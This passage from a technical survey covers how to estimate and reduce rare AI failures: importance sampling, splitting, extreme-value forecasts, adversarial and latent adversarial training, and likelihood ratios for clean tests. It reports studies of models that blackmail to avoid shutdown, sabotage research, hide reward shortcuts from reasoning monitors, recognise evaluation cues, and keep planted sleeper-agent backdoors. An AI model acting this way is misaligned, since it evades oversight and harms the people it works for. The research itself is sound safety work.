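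A simpler search replayed the starting conditions from which the agent had failed during training, beginning with the most recent. It often beat random sampling by a wide margin, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, presumably because the agent had learned to handle those conditions.

The estimates also helped choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Under random sampling, 36 of them never failed, so a developer would have had no basis for choosing among those. With the failure predictor, the developer could pick a version more than three times as reliable.

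Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as a sign that the predictor covered all the important kinds of failure. They could judge that accuracy because they had separately measured the true rates by ordinary sampling, using 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. A tester who uses importance sampling because ordinary sampling would take too many episodes cannot make the same check.

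They suggest running ordinary sampling alongside the predictor and using the ordinary estimate if it turns up several failures. At worst this doubles the computation. It guards against a poor predictor when failures are fairly common, but gives little protection at the very low rates where the predictor is most useful.

### Rare tokens in small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a test in which they could check the answers. They asked how likely a model was, given a random string of tokens, to have a particular, improbable token as its top choice for the next one. The strings imitated eight kinds of text, such as Python code and Spanish, with each token drawn independently. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers.

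To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each kind. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target token.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token and then apply importance weights. One uses gradients to find which tokens tend to raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more likely at each position independently. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

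The other two methods run the model on ordinary strings, record its *activations* (the internal numbers from which it calculates its output), and extrapolate, without searching for such an input. The more successful one splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this makes 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. The simpler method fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

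Both search methods did better than both extrapolation methods. The position-by-position search did best on the smaller models and the random walk did best on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The fitted curve did only slightly better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because some failures may be practically impossible to find. Their example is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. They also had in mind a model that behaves well until it sees evidence of deployment. If testers cannot guess what that evidence would look like, both search and importance sampling will fail.

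Researchers at the same organisation, the Alignment Research Center, have since made much more accurate estimates without searching, but only for networks with random, untrained weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the known distribution of inputs and, without running any inputs through the network, calculates layer by layer the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a normal distribution.

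On networks 256 units wide, the new method used about as much computing as drawing 5,695 ordinary samples. Estimating a probability p from n samples gives an average squared error of about p/n, while guessing zero gives p², so sampling that many times is worse than guessing zero once p falls below one in 5,695. The new method's relative error was below 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower than that. However, training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the researchers expect that handling this structure would require a record of how training produced the weights.

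### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the rare-token test with *multilevel splitting*, a technique from physics. A one-in-a-million event is hard to sample, but it may be the last of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the stage before. A few hundred draws per stage are enough to estimate each of these probabilities roughly.

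Splitting needs a score that shows how close a case is to failing. Parulekar and Liu use the gap between the target token's score and the best score among all other tokens, which reaches zero when the model is about to choose the target. For a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

P(gap ≥ 0) = P(gap ≥ L₁) × P(gap ≥ L₂, given gap ≥ L₁) × …

The method starts with a population of ordinary activations and sets the first level so that a reasonable share of them lie above it. It discards the rest, copies the survivors to restore the population, and shifts the copies at random while keeping them above the level. It then sets a higher level and repeats. When the level reaches zero, the method multiplies the shares from every round to estimate the failure rate.

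Uesato and colleagues had ruled out classical methods of this kind for their agents because each episode either ended in failure or did not, which gave no gradual signal to work with. A language model's scores do provide such a signal.

Parulekar and Liu worked on activations because, for the rarest tokens, searches over inputs often found no input that produced the target, which made the estimate exactly zero. This is the extreme case of a missed cluster, in which the search misses every failure. Extrapolation by recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting gave estimates that were centred closer to the true values but varied more from token to token.

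The best method therefore depended on how the researchers scored mistakes. If a tenfold overestimate counts as equally bad as a tenfold underestimate, splitting beat recombination on all three models. But Wu and Hilton had used a score that punishes underestimates more heavily:

penalty = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1, where t is the true probability and e the estimate

An estimate a hundred times too high gets a penalty of 3.6, and one a hundred times too low gets 94. Recombination scored better than splitting because its estimates were usually too high.

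The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates before scoring them, which required knowing the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu devised a family of scores that stay finite at zero, with a parameter that sets how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

They suggest that someone auditing a system for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that overestimates failure rates, while someone more concerned about false alarms may prefer splitting. This is sensible, but recombination overestimates because it relies on a doubtful assumption of independence, and it could underestimate in another model. A tester who wants a safety margin could instead multiply a less biased estimate by a chosen factor, though this doesn't work if the estimate is zero.

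Splitting on activations draws its random shifts from a distribution that the researchers fitted to ordinary activations, and their worst underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails. The method may also reach activations that no possible text could produce. Parulekar and Liu regard the results as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate. Even the true values are uncertain for the lowest probabilities, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

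### Whole responses

A harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long and take many forms, so a single token represents it poorly. Several groups have therefore held the user's request fixed and estimated the probability that a randomly sampled response is harmful.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that this probability is often small but not zero. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests.

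The researchers use an unsafe version of the same model as their search distribution. They average the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. A larger multiple makes harmful responses more common, but it also makes the steered model less like the original, so the importance weights vary more. To keep the two models close, the researchers can mix some of the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at every token, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Mixing also ensures that the steered model can produce anything the original can.

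The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The researchers could check the estimates only for requests where direct sampling had found some harmful responses, so the method remains untested at rates far below one in 10,000. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, this method was one of the two that missed the milder toxic stories.

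The method also needs a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. Importance sampling makes a judge's false alarms more damaging. In the medical example, an ordinary response has an importance weight of 2, so a single false alarm in 1,000 draws would add 2/1,000 to an estimate that should be one in a million.

Yang and colleagues reached much rarer events by changing the model's weights instead of its activations. Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of harmful responses, which may be too rare to collect, but Yang and colleagues train the modified model on a stand-in signal instead. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal might be the probability of a delete command. A signal that is too broad mostly wastes samples on harmless cases, but one that is too narrow is more dangerous because the search will undersample the failures it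 leaves out and the estimate will probably be too low.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with independently established probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, those rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computing used to train the modified model. After training, 128 draws from GPT-2 usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Such an estimate is imprecise, but it can distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion, which 128 ordinary draws could not do. A rival method, described in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), explores responses through small random changes. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

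Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a separate search distribution. They have it write many responses at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn out badly. They copy responses from the small groups that seem most likely to turn out badly and drop some from the crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

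The method's samples remain valid when the definition of failure changes. When reused for the widened definition of a toxic story, they gave estimates between 2.9 and 3.3 in 10,000, compared with a measured rate of 2.9. The tradeoff is a smaller gain in efficiency. For an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the better versions were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and estimates from separate runs varied by more than the probability itself.

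### From single requests to a deployment

Users send a deployed chatbot many different requests, and most of the danger may come from a few that no tester has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risky the worst of these requests will be. They define a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A request that has produced only safe answers may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and such small chances add up over many requests.

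The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for a transformed version of the elicitation probability, and this implies that for large n

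−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + k × ln n

They estimate the constants c and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test, then extend the straight line to larger n.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000. The corresponding values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so multiplying n by ten has reduced −ln Q by a third. If the pattern continues, −ln Q will be 6.1 for n = 10,000 and 4.1 for n = 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would then get a bad response about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst request in the test.

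To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They used as few as 100 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than a factor of a thousand on average.

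Forecasts made by fitting a line to the top ten requests were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, was too low 72% of the time. For safety, forecasts that are too high are preferable to ones that are too low, but Jones and colleagues regard both methods as biased because an unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time.

In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling also gave accurate forecasts. They suggested using importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues have since provided a way to do so. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict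 fairly accurately how likely it was that at least one of the remaining requests exceeded a given level of risk.

Their reworded requests also show that a forecast can depend heavily on the exact mix of requests. Ordinary paraphrases, not designed to defeat the model, sometimes changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimate from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The lower figure is based on 1,000 samples from a steered model, so the search may have missed the most likely harmful responses. The higher figure is large enough to check by direct sampling.

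Jones and colleagues assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, only in greater numbers. This assumption fails when people adapt their requests to whatever the model lets through. Jones and colleagues also note that optimising for failures during testing can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and still miss others.

Optimising a policy against a learned objective also breaks the assumption, so a very low estimated rate offers less protection than it seems to. A KL budget of one nat could raise a one-in-a-million failure to 9.5% of responses, and could still raise a one-in-a-billion failure to about 5.9%.

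## Retraining on the failures a search finds

A developer who learns that a chatbot invents clinical trials will usually want to stop it as well as know how often it happens. The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which retrains the system on the failures that a search found. The retrained system will usually handle those cases better, but its behavior on cases nobody found is much less certain.

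### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training adjusts a system's parameters, θ, to make its average loss over the base distribution as small as possible:

minimise over θ: the sum over all cases x of p(x) × L(θ, x)

Here p(x) is the probability of case x, and L(θ, x) is the system's loss on it. Worst-case training considers only the case where the system does worst:

minimise over θ: the largest L(θ, x) among all permitted cases x

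This formula leaves out the probabilities, so a case that occurs once in a million draws counts as much as one that occurs in half of all draws.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to catch the chatbot's invented trials, and the classifier gives each of them only a one in 10,000 chance of being bad. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which here is 9.2. If the loss on all other responses averages 0.05, the invented trials, at one response in a million, add 0.0000092 to the average. Learning to catch every one of them would lower the average loss by about 0.02%, and so would a barely noticeable improvement on ordinary responses. In practice, training usually gives the classifier no incentive at all to catch them, because a training set of 100,000 random responses will probably contain none.

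If a search finds 1,000 invented trials and the developer adds them to the 100,000 random responses, they make up about 1% of the data, almost 10,000 times their natural share. They contribute 0.091 to the average loss, nearly twice as much as everything else combined, so training can no longer reduce the average much without lowering the loss on them.

Adding these cases makes invented trials far more common in the training data than in use, so the classifier may reject too many genuine citations that resemble them. Importance weights would correct the imbalance, but they would also reduce the added cases' weight back to one part in a million, which would defeat the purpose of adding them.

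Nobody can calculate the largest loss over every possible text, so developers search for failures instead. They train the system, search for possible failures, have the overseer confirm and label them, add the confirmed cases to the data and retrain. The new version may fail in new places, so they repeat the process until the search stops finding failures or the budget runs out. The largest loss found is only a lower limit on the true maximum, so retraining may cut the loss to nearly zero on every case found so far without changing that maximum.

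### Three possible outcomes

If the last search finds nothing, the retraining may have corrected the learned objective, so that the classifier now rejects all invented trials, or it may have fixed only the cases found. If most of those cases involved heart drugs, the classifier may now be more likely to reject any citation about heart drugs and still accept invented cancer trials.

Retraining may instead teach the classifier to recognise the test. The cases searchers find often share a style, like the odd wording from Redwood's rewriting tool, and a system can learn to be careful only where it detects that style. A more capable system might detect other signs that someone is checking, or begin to fail in ways the overseer doesn't notice.

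Repeating the same attack will not tell the developer which of these has happened. Other measurements might.

| Measurement | Objective corrected | Found cases patched | Test recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same attack | Few failures | Usually few failures | Few failures |
| Attack of a different kind | Fewer failures than before | About as many as before | Depends on whether it looks like a test |
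| Random cases from real use | Fewer failures | About as many as before | As many as before, or more |
| Same cases without the signs of testing | No change | No change | More failures |

The random cases have to be ones the developer has not used for training or for choosing between versions. They also show whether the classifier has started rejecting good responses. For failures as rare as the invented trials, the developer has to rely on fresh attacks or importance sampling instead.

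By these standards, earlier attempts did not correct the models. Redwood's retrained classifier took twice as long to fool but missed as many injuries in random text as before. KataGo's defences stopped known attacks but failed against newly trained opponents. Adv-RM's retrained reward model did resist the attack method that had supplied its extra training data.

### How far a patch extends

Retraining a model on some of its failures can also fix many similar ones it wasn't trained on. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this on a text-message spam filter by disguising 10% of the spam in the training set in two ways, inserting extra characters and adding invisible ones. After retraining on these messages, the filter did almost as well against similar disguises it had never seen as a filter with full adversarial training. The largest gap was 2.3 percentage points, and the filter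 with less adversarial training did slightly better on two of the unseen disguises.

The protection was not enough against attacks that work by another mechanism, such as changing how the characters are encoded. The paper calls the benefit "class-bounded", so the retraining does more than patch individual failures but does not fully correct the underlying problem.

Models that score text show a similar pattern. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers reward models and the models search engines use to find and rank documents. When models were trained against attacks that swap words or characters, those attacks needed more edits to succeed. This training had weak or mixed effects on attacks that insert content, and in some cases made them easier. Training on inserted content gave the best protection against insertion but usually helped less against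 swaps. For reward models, however, it also helped noticeably against swaps.

The added robustness did not have to reduce ordinary performance. This makes retraining worthwhile for a developer who knows roughly which attacks to expect and can retrain when a new one appears, as with a spam filter. A developer can't rely on retraining later if the system's first unforeseen failure would be a catastrophe.

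### More rounds and stronger attackers

Repeating the loop of search and retraining many times might extend the protection to more kinds of input. Early experiments with human attackers mostly stopped after one to three rounds. In one that ran for a single round, the adversarial data improved accuracy only on adversarial tests. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran twenty rounds.

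Researchers trained a model to judge whether a statement follows from a paragraph. In each round, paid workers wrote 550 statements about a set of ten paragraphs. They earned a bonus for every statement that fooled the current model but that other workers could still label correctly. The researchers then retrained the model before the next round. Two other groups wrote the same number of statements, one with no model to fool and the other against a model that never changed.

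Over the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the best model. After twenty, the model trained on attacks against its own successive versions made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Training on attacks against the fixed model gave a result in between. This supports Redwood's later view that it should have retrained more often. As the rounds went on, the statements written against the updated model became grammatically more complex and fooled it less often. They also resembled one another less than the statements in the other groups did.

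The test consisted of nearly 1,000 statements that experts wrote without trying to fool a model, so the gain extended beyond text that looked like an attack. The gain is fair evidence of correction within the ten paragraphs, but the correction was incomplete, because the best model reached 84.4% accuracy and people reached 93.2%. On two standard tests that used other texts, all three final models did about as well as their starting model. Adversarial statements also cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones. Today's language models are far stronger than those of 2021, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but few experiments since have compared the methods over so many rounds.

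Stronger attackers may also help. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), researchers trained an attacking language model and a defending one together. Training against an attacker with 14 billion parameters produced a safer defender than training against one with 7 billion, and the defenders remained helpful. When both models started from scratch, the defender came to dominate, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. A good attacker needed training in exploiting the defender's weaknesses; removing its tendency to refuse harmful requests was not enough.

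These results give some support to the hope, which Tseng and colleagues expressed for KataGo, that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks would produce general robustness. No experiment reached the point where every kind of new attack failed, but most stopped well short of what a large developer could afford.

### Cases like the test, and reasons for the right answer

The content of the added examples may matter as much as their number. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in pursuit of a goal.

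The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the test, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. For a second version, they told the assistant to think carefully about its values while responding, then deleted that instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in these transcripts, but also tended to explain its ethical reasons. The third dataset had no such scenarios. In it, a user described an ethical dilemma of their own, and the assistant gave advice.

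| Training data | Amount | Misaligned behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, bait not taken | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice conversations were much less like the test than the scenarios were, yet training on them worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the replies appears to explain much of this result. Claude had rewritten every reply to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no added training.

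A low rate on the test could still come from a fix that works only on similar scenarios, so Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment in the audit. The model trained on advice conversations had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is less controlled because the two models differ in other ways.

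The researchers think training directly on such a test is risky, because it removes the developer's evidence of a problem but leaves most of the problem in place. They still think it makes sense for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to one particular trick.

Other findings suggest why the direct approach generalised badly. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour was apparently tied to the Claude character. Its earlier safety training had also consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those conversations made the test results improve faster, even though the tools were useless for the task.

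The case for teaching reasons is therefore good but not settled. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. The audit also covers a finite list of failures, so it cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

### Failures that become harder to see

Training can reduce the failures an overseer sees without reducing the failures that occur. Google found an example by accident, which Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning reward without properly doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to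 36.4%.

According to the full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased by that much, those that the reasoning didn't mention became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not hold for a larger run.

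An overseer who searched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the solutions got worse. It therefore helps to keep at least one source of evidence out of training. Signs of observation also matter. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), every trained version of a model was more likely to think an episode was an evaluation when a cue indicated that a monitor was watching.

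Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that adversarial training can leave a deliberately planted behaviour in place and make the model better at recognising when to show it. The later *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found less consistent results in five models, built from two sizes of Llama, that each had a harmless planted behaviour. The researchers tried to remove the behaviour by further training on ordinary prompts, without searching for failures. Whether this worked depended on the model, the algorithm used to plant the behaviour and how the training examples had been made, and these factors sometimes had the opposite effect from the one found in 2024.

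Training on normal helpful answers mostly removed the planted behaviour from one of the five models. Training on answers in the style of a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four. But when the researchers trained the Llama 70B models to talk normally again, the behaviour returned, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some runs with normal answers, the behaviour disappeared early but came back as the same training continued.

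A developer can further check a repair by training the repaired system on something unrelated and then repeating the test. If the failure comes back, the repair only suppressed it. Deliberately planted behaviours may be harder or easier to remove than faults that arise by themselves, and experiments of this kind can't show which.

### An adversary that changes activations

Some failures are hard to train away because they occur on inputs nobody can write, such as convincing evidence that the system is in real use. *Latent adversarial training* avoids this problem by letting the adversary alter the network's activations instead of its input. It is a practical method related to the relaxed adversarial training that Redwood studied.

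To see the difference, divide a network into two parts. The early layers, f, turn an input x into activations, and the later layers, g, turn the activations into an output. An adversary that works on inputs looks for a small change δ to x that makes the output as wrong as possible, and training minimises the resulting loss:

minimise over θ: the sum over training cases of the largest L(g(f(x + δ)), y)

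where y is the correct output and δ may not exceed a set size. An adversary that works on activations adds the change later:

minimise over θ: the sum over training cases of the largest L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, explain why training against perturbed activations might reach failures that a search over inputs misses. A network's inner layers represent concepts in a more compact and abstract form than the enormous variety of possible inputs. A modest shift in the activations may therefore put the network in the state that some unknown input would have caused. The shift is also easier to find, because an algorithm can adjust activations gradually, while text changes only by whole tokens.

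The adversary will reach some activations that no input could produce, which makes the standard stricter than necessary. A network that withstood every permitted shift would also withstand any input whose activations lay within that range, but some of the training may be wasted on states that never occur.

Casper and colleagues compared training against adversarial changes to activations with training against adversarial changes near the input and training under random shifts of the same size. They tested all three on kinds of attack that the training had not included. On images, all the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness came from training against changes to activations. Most models trained against changes to the input became more vulnerable to the 18 unseen kinds of attack.

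The advantage of working on activations rather than inputs was much smaller on Redwood's injury data. Casper and colleagues measured how far each method improved the available trade-offs between ordinary and adversarial performance. Working on activations gave a 68% greater improvement for images, but only a 1.1% greater improvement for injuries, where the unseen attacks were snippets from Redwood's own adversarial test sets. With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, working on activations usually matched or beat working on inputs at suppressing undesirable text. It was less reliable at removing planted behaviours. Working on inputs did better on one of two datasets, and under some settings all three methods entrenched the behaviour.

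The results also depended on which layer the adversary altered, and the researchers found no principled way to choose the size of the shift. A developer who expects a particular failure can tune these settings against it, but tuning for unforeseen failures is much harder.

Later versions give the adversary a definite target. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) pairs each prompt with a harmless answer and a harmful one, and the adversary steers the model towards the harmful one. In the form used in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the adversary tries to increase, and training tries to reduce,

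L(harmless answer) − L(harmful answer)

The developer now has to know what the bad behaviour looks like, but still does not need the input that would trigger it. This trade-off is useful for an agent that might delete data once it believed it was unobserved, because the developer can easily describe the deletion but not the evidence that would convince the agent.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the same idea to general traits. The adversary pushes a model towards agreeing with undesirable statements about its personality, and training makes it hold to the desirable response. Like Anthropic's use of advice conversations, this method relies on a broad disposition carrying over to situations missing from the training data, so a fair test has to use such situations.

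## What it means when a search finds nothing

After several rounds of search and retraining, a developer's next search may find no failures. This result is reassuring to the extent that the same search would have been likely to find failures in a bad version of the system. With random sampling, the tester can calculate that likelihood.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean sample

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers at one of two rates, p₁ if it is a riskier version and p₀ if it is a safer one. A test of n independent prompts finds nothing with probability (1 − p₁)^n in the first case and (1 − p₀)^n in the second. The *likelihood ratio* divides one by the other:

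likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)]^n

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a clean result is if the chatbot is the safer version. The tester multiplies the earlier odds that the chatbot is the safer version by this ratio to get the new odds.

Kaur calculates how strongly a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, favours the safer of two versions when its harm rate is half that of the riskier one. If the riskier version's rate is 1%, it passes with probability 0.54% and the safer version passes with probability 7.4%, so a clean result favours the safer version by 13.7 to one. A tester who began with even odds should then be 93% confident of having the safer version. If the riskier version's rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 1.3 to one, and the same tester should be 56% confident.

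When the failure rates are small, the ratio is close to e^(n(p₁ − p₀)), so it depends on how many more failures the tester should have expected from the riskier version. That difference is 2.6 failures in the first case and 0.26 in the second. For the chatbot that invents a clinical trial once in a million responses, even 100,000 clean responses would give a ratio of only 1.05 to one in favour of a version that does so half as often.

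The strength of the evidence also depends on which two harm rates are compared. If the alternative is a chatbot that never gives a harmful answer, instead of one that does so half as often, 520 clean prompts are 186 times as likely under the alternative as under a harm rate of 1%, and 1.7 times as likely as under a rate of 0.1%. The rule of three needs no second rate, but it gives only an upper limit on the harm rate and doesn't show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind.

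### One failure against none

If the test turns up exactly one failure, the evidence in favour of the riskier version is

(p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − 1)

The first factor comes from the failure and is 2 when the riskier version fails twice as often as the safer one. The second comes from the other n − 1 prompts, which produced no failures and so favour the safer version. The table gives both results for 520 prompts.

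| Riskier version's harm rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer version | 6.8 to 1 for the safer version |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer version | 1.8 to 1 for the safer version |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer version | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier version |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer version | 1.9 to 1 for the riskier version |

One failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the riskier version's harm rate is about (ln 2)/n for n prompts, or 0.13% for 520. Each then shifts the odds between the two versions by a factor of about 1.4. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result at lower rates and weaker at higher ones. Kaur uses the higher-rate case to argue that safety benchmarks are worth more than their critics think.

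That is right about clean results, but the comparison is slightly misleading. Kaur points out that above a rate of about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the safer version, because the riskier one should have failed more often. The two results favour different versions, with the clean result as the stronger evidence, only at rates between 0.13% and 0.27%.

A single reproduced failure also nearly proves that the system can produce the harmful output, leaving only the chance of a false alarm. A sample with no failures provides little evidence about whether it can.

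### The lowest rate a benchmark can address

A tester who wants a clean result to multiply the odds of safety by K can set the likelihood ratio equal to K and solve for the harm rate. When the safer version has half the riskier one's rate, the answer is

p₁ ≈ 2 × (ln K)/n

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly test at most 100,000 independent prompts. A test of that size can double the odds only if the harm rate is at least 1.4 in 100,000. If the harm is rarer, no feasible benchmark can provide even that much evidence.

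The right K depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a tester who starts from even odds needs K = 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. A developer with an automatic judge might lower the limit a thousandfold by checking 100 million responses, but only if the judge's false alarms were rarer than the new limit. Testers can also avoid the limit by counting something more common, such as borderline answers as well as clearly harmful ones. A clean result is then evidence about borderline answers, and the tester needs some reason to think that the rate of rare catastrophic answers changes with the rate of borderline ones. Kaur leaves open whether methods that adapt to earlier results could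 do better than passive testing. Importance sampling has already done better in some experiments, but only where its search distribution covered the failures.

### An unsuccessful search

The same reasoning applies to adversarial search if the tester counts whole search campaigns instead of prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign reports a failure when the system is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it reports one when the system is acceptably safe. If n independent campaigns find nothing,

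likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]^n

Kaur's example of a good search has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. One unsuccessful campaign then favours safety by 0.9/0.1, or nine to one, which raises a tester's confidence in safety from 50% to 90%. If the harm rate is 0.1%, a random sample would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. Two unsuccessful campaigns favour safety by 81 to one, and three by 729 to one.

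If a campaign is equally likely to succeed against unsafe and safe systems, say with q₁ and q₀ both 0.9, the ratio is exactly 1 however many campaigns fail, and the failures do not help to tell the two apart. A search can succeed this often against a safe system if its judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, or if the searchers count faults so minor that every system has some. The success rate against unsafe systems is therefore a poor measure of a search by itself. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five unsuccessful campaigns give a ratio of only 7.6 to one, less than a single unsuccessful campaign of the good search.

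The formula compares the two chances of finding nothing, which can differ greatly even when the success rates are similar. Redwood's contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first injury classifier and 26 minutes in the last. If failures turned up at a constant average rate, a one-hour search would find nothing 1% of the time against the first classifier and 10% of the time against the last. The success rates are 99% and 90%, yet an unsuccessful hour would favour the better classifier by ten to one. But such hours would be rare, so measuring how long it takes to find each failure, as Redwood did, is more useful.

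The exponent n has to count independent campaigns. An expert who sends a chatbot a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, because a wrong idea at the start can spoil all hundred. Kaur requires each repeat to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed. Counting the messages as separate trials would make the search seem far more thorough than it was, and Kaur considers this the most likely way to misuse the formula.

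### Planting known flaws

Testers seldom know either rate. Measuring q₁ requires running the search on systems known to be unsafe, and a developer who could already identify such systems would have less need for the search. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable.

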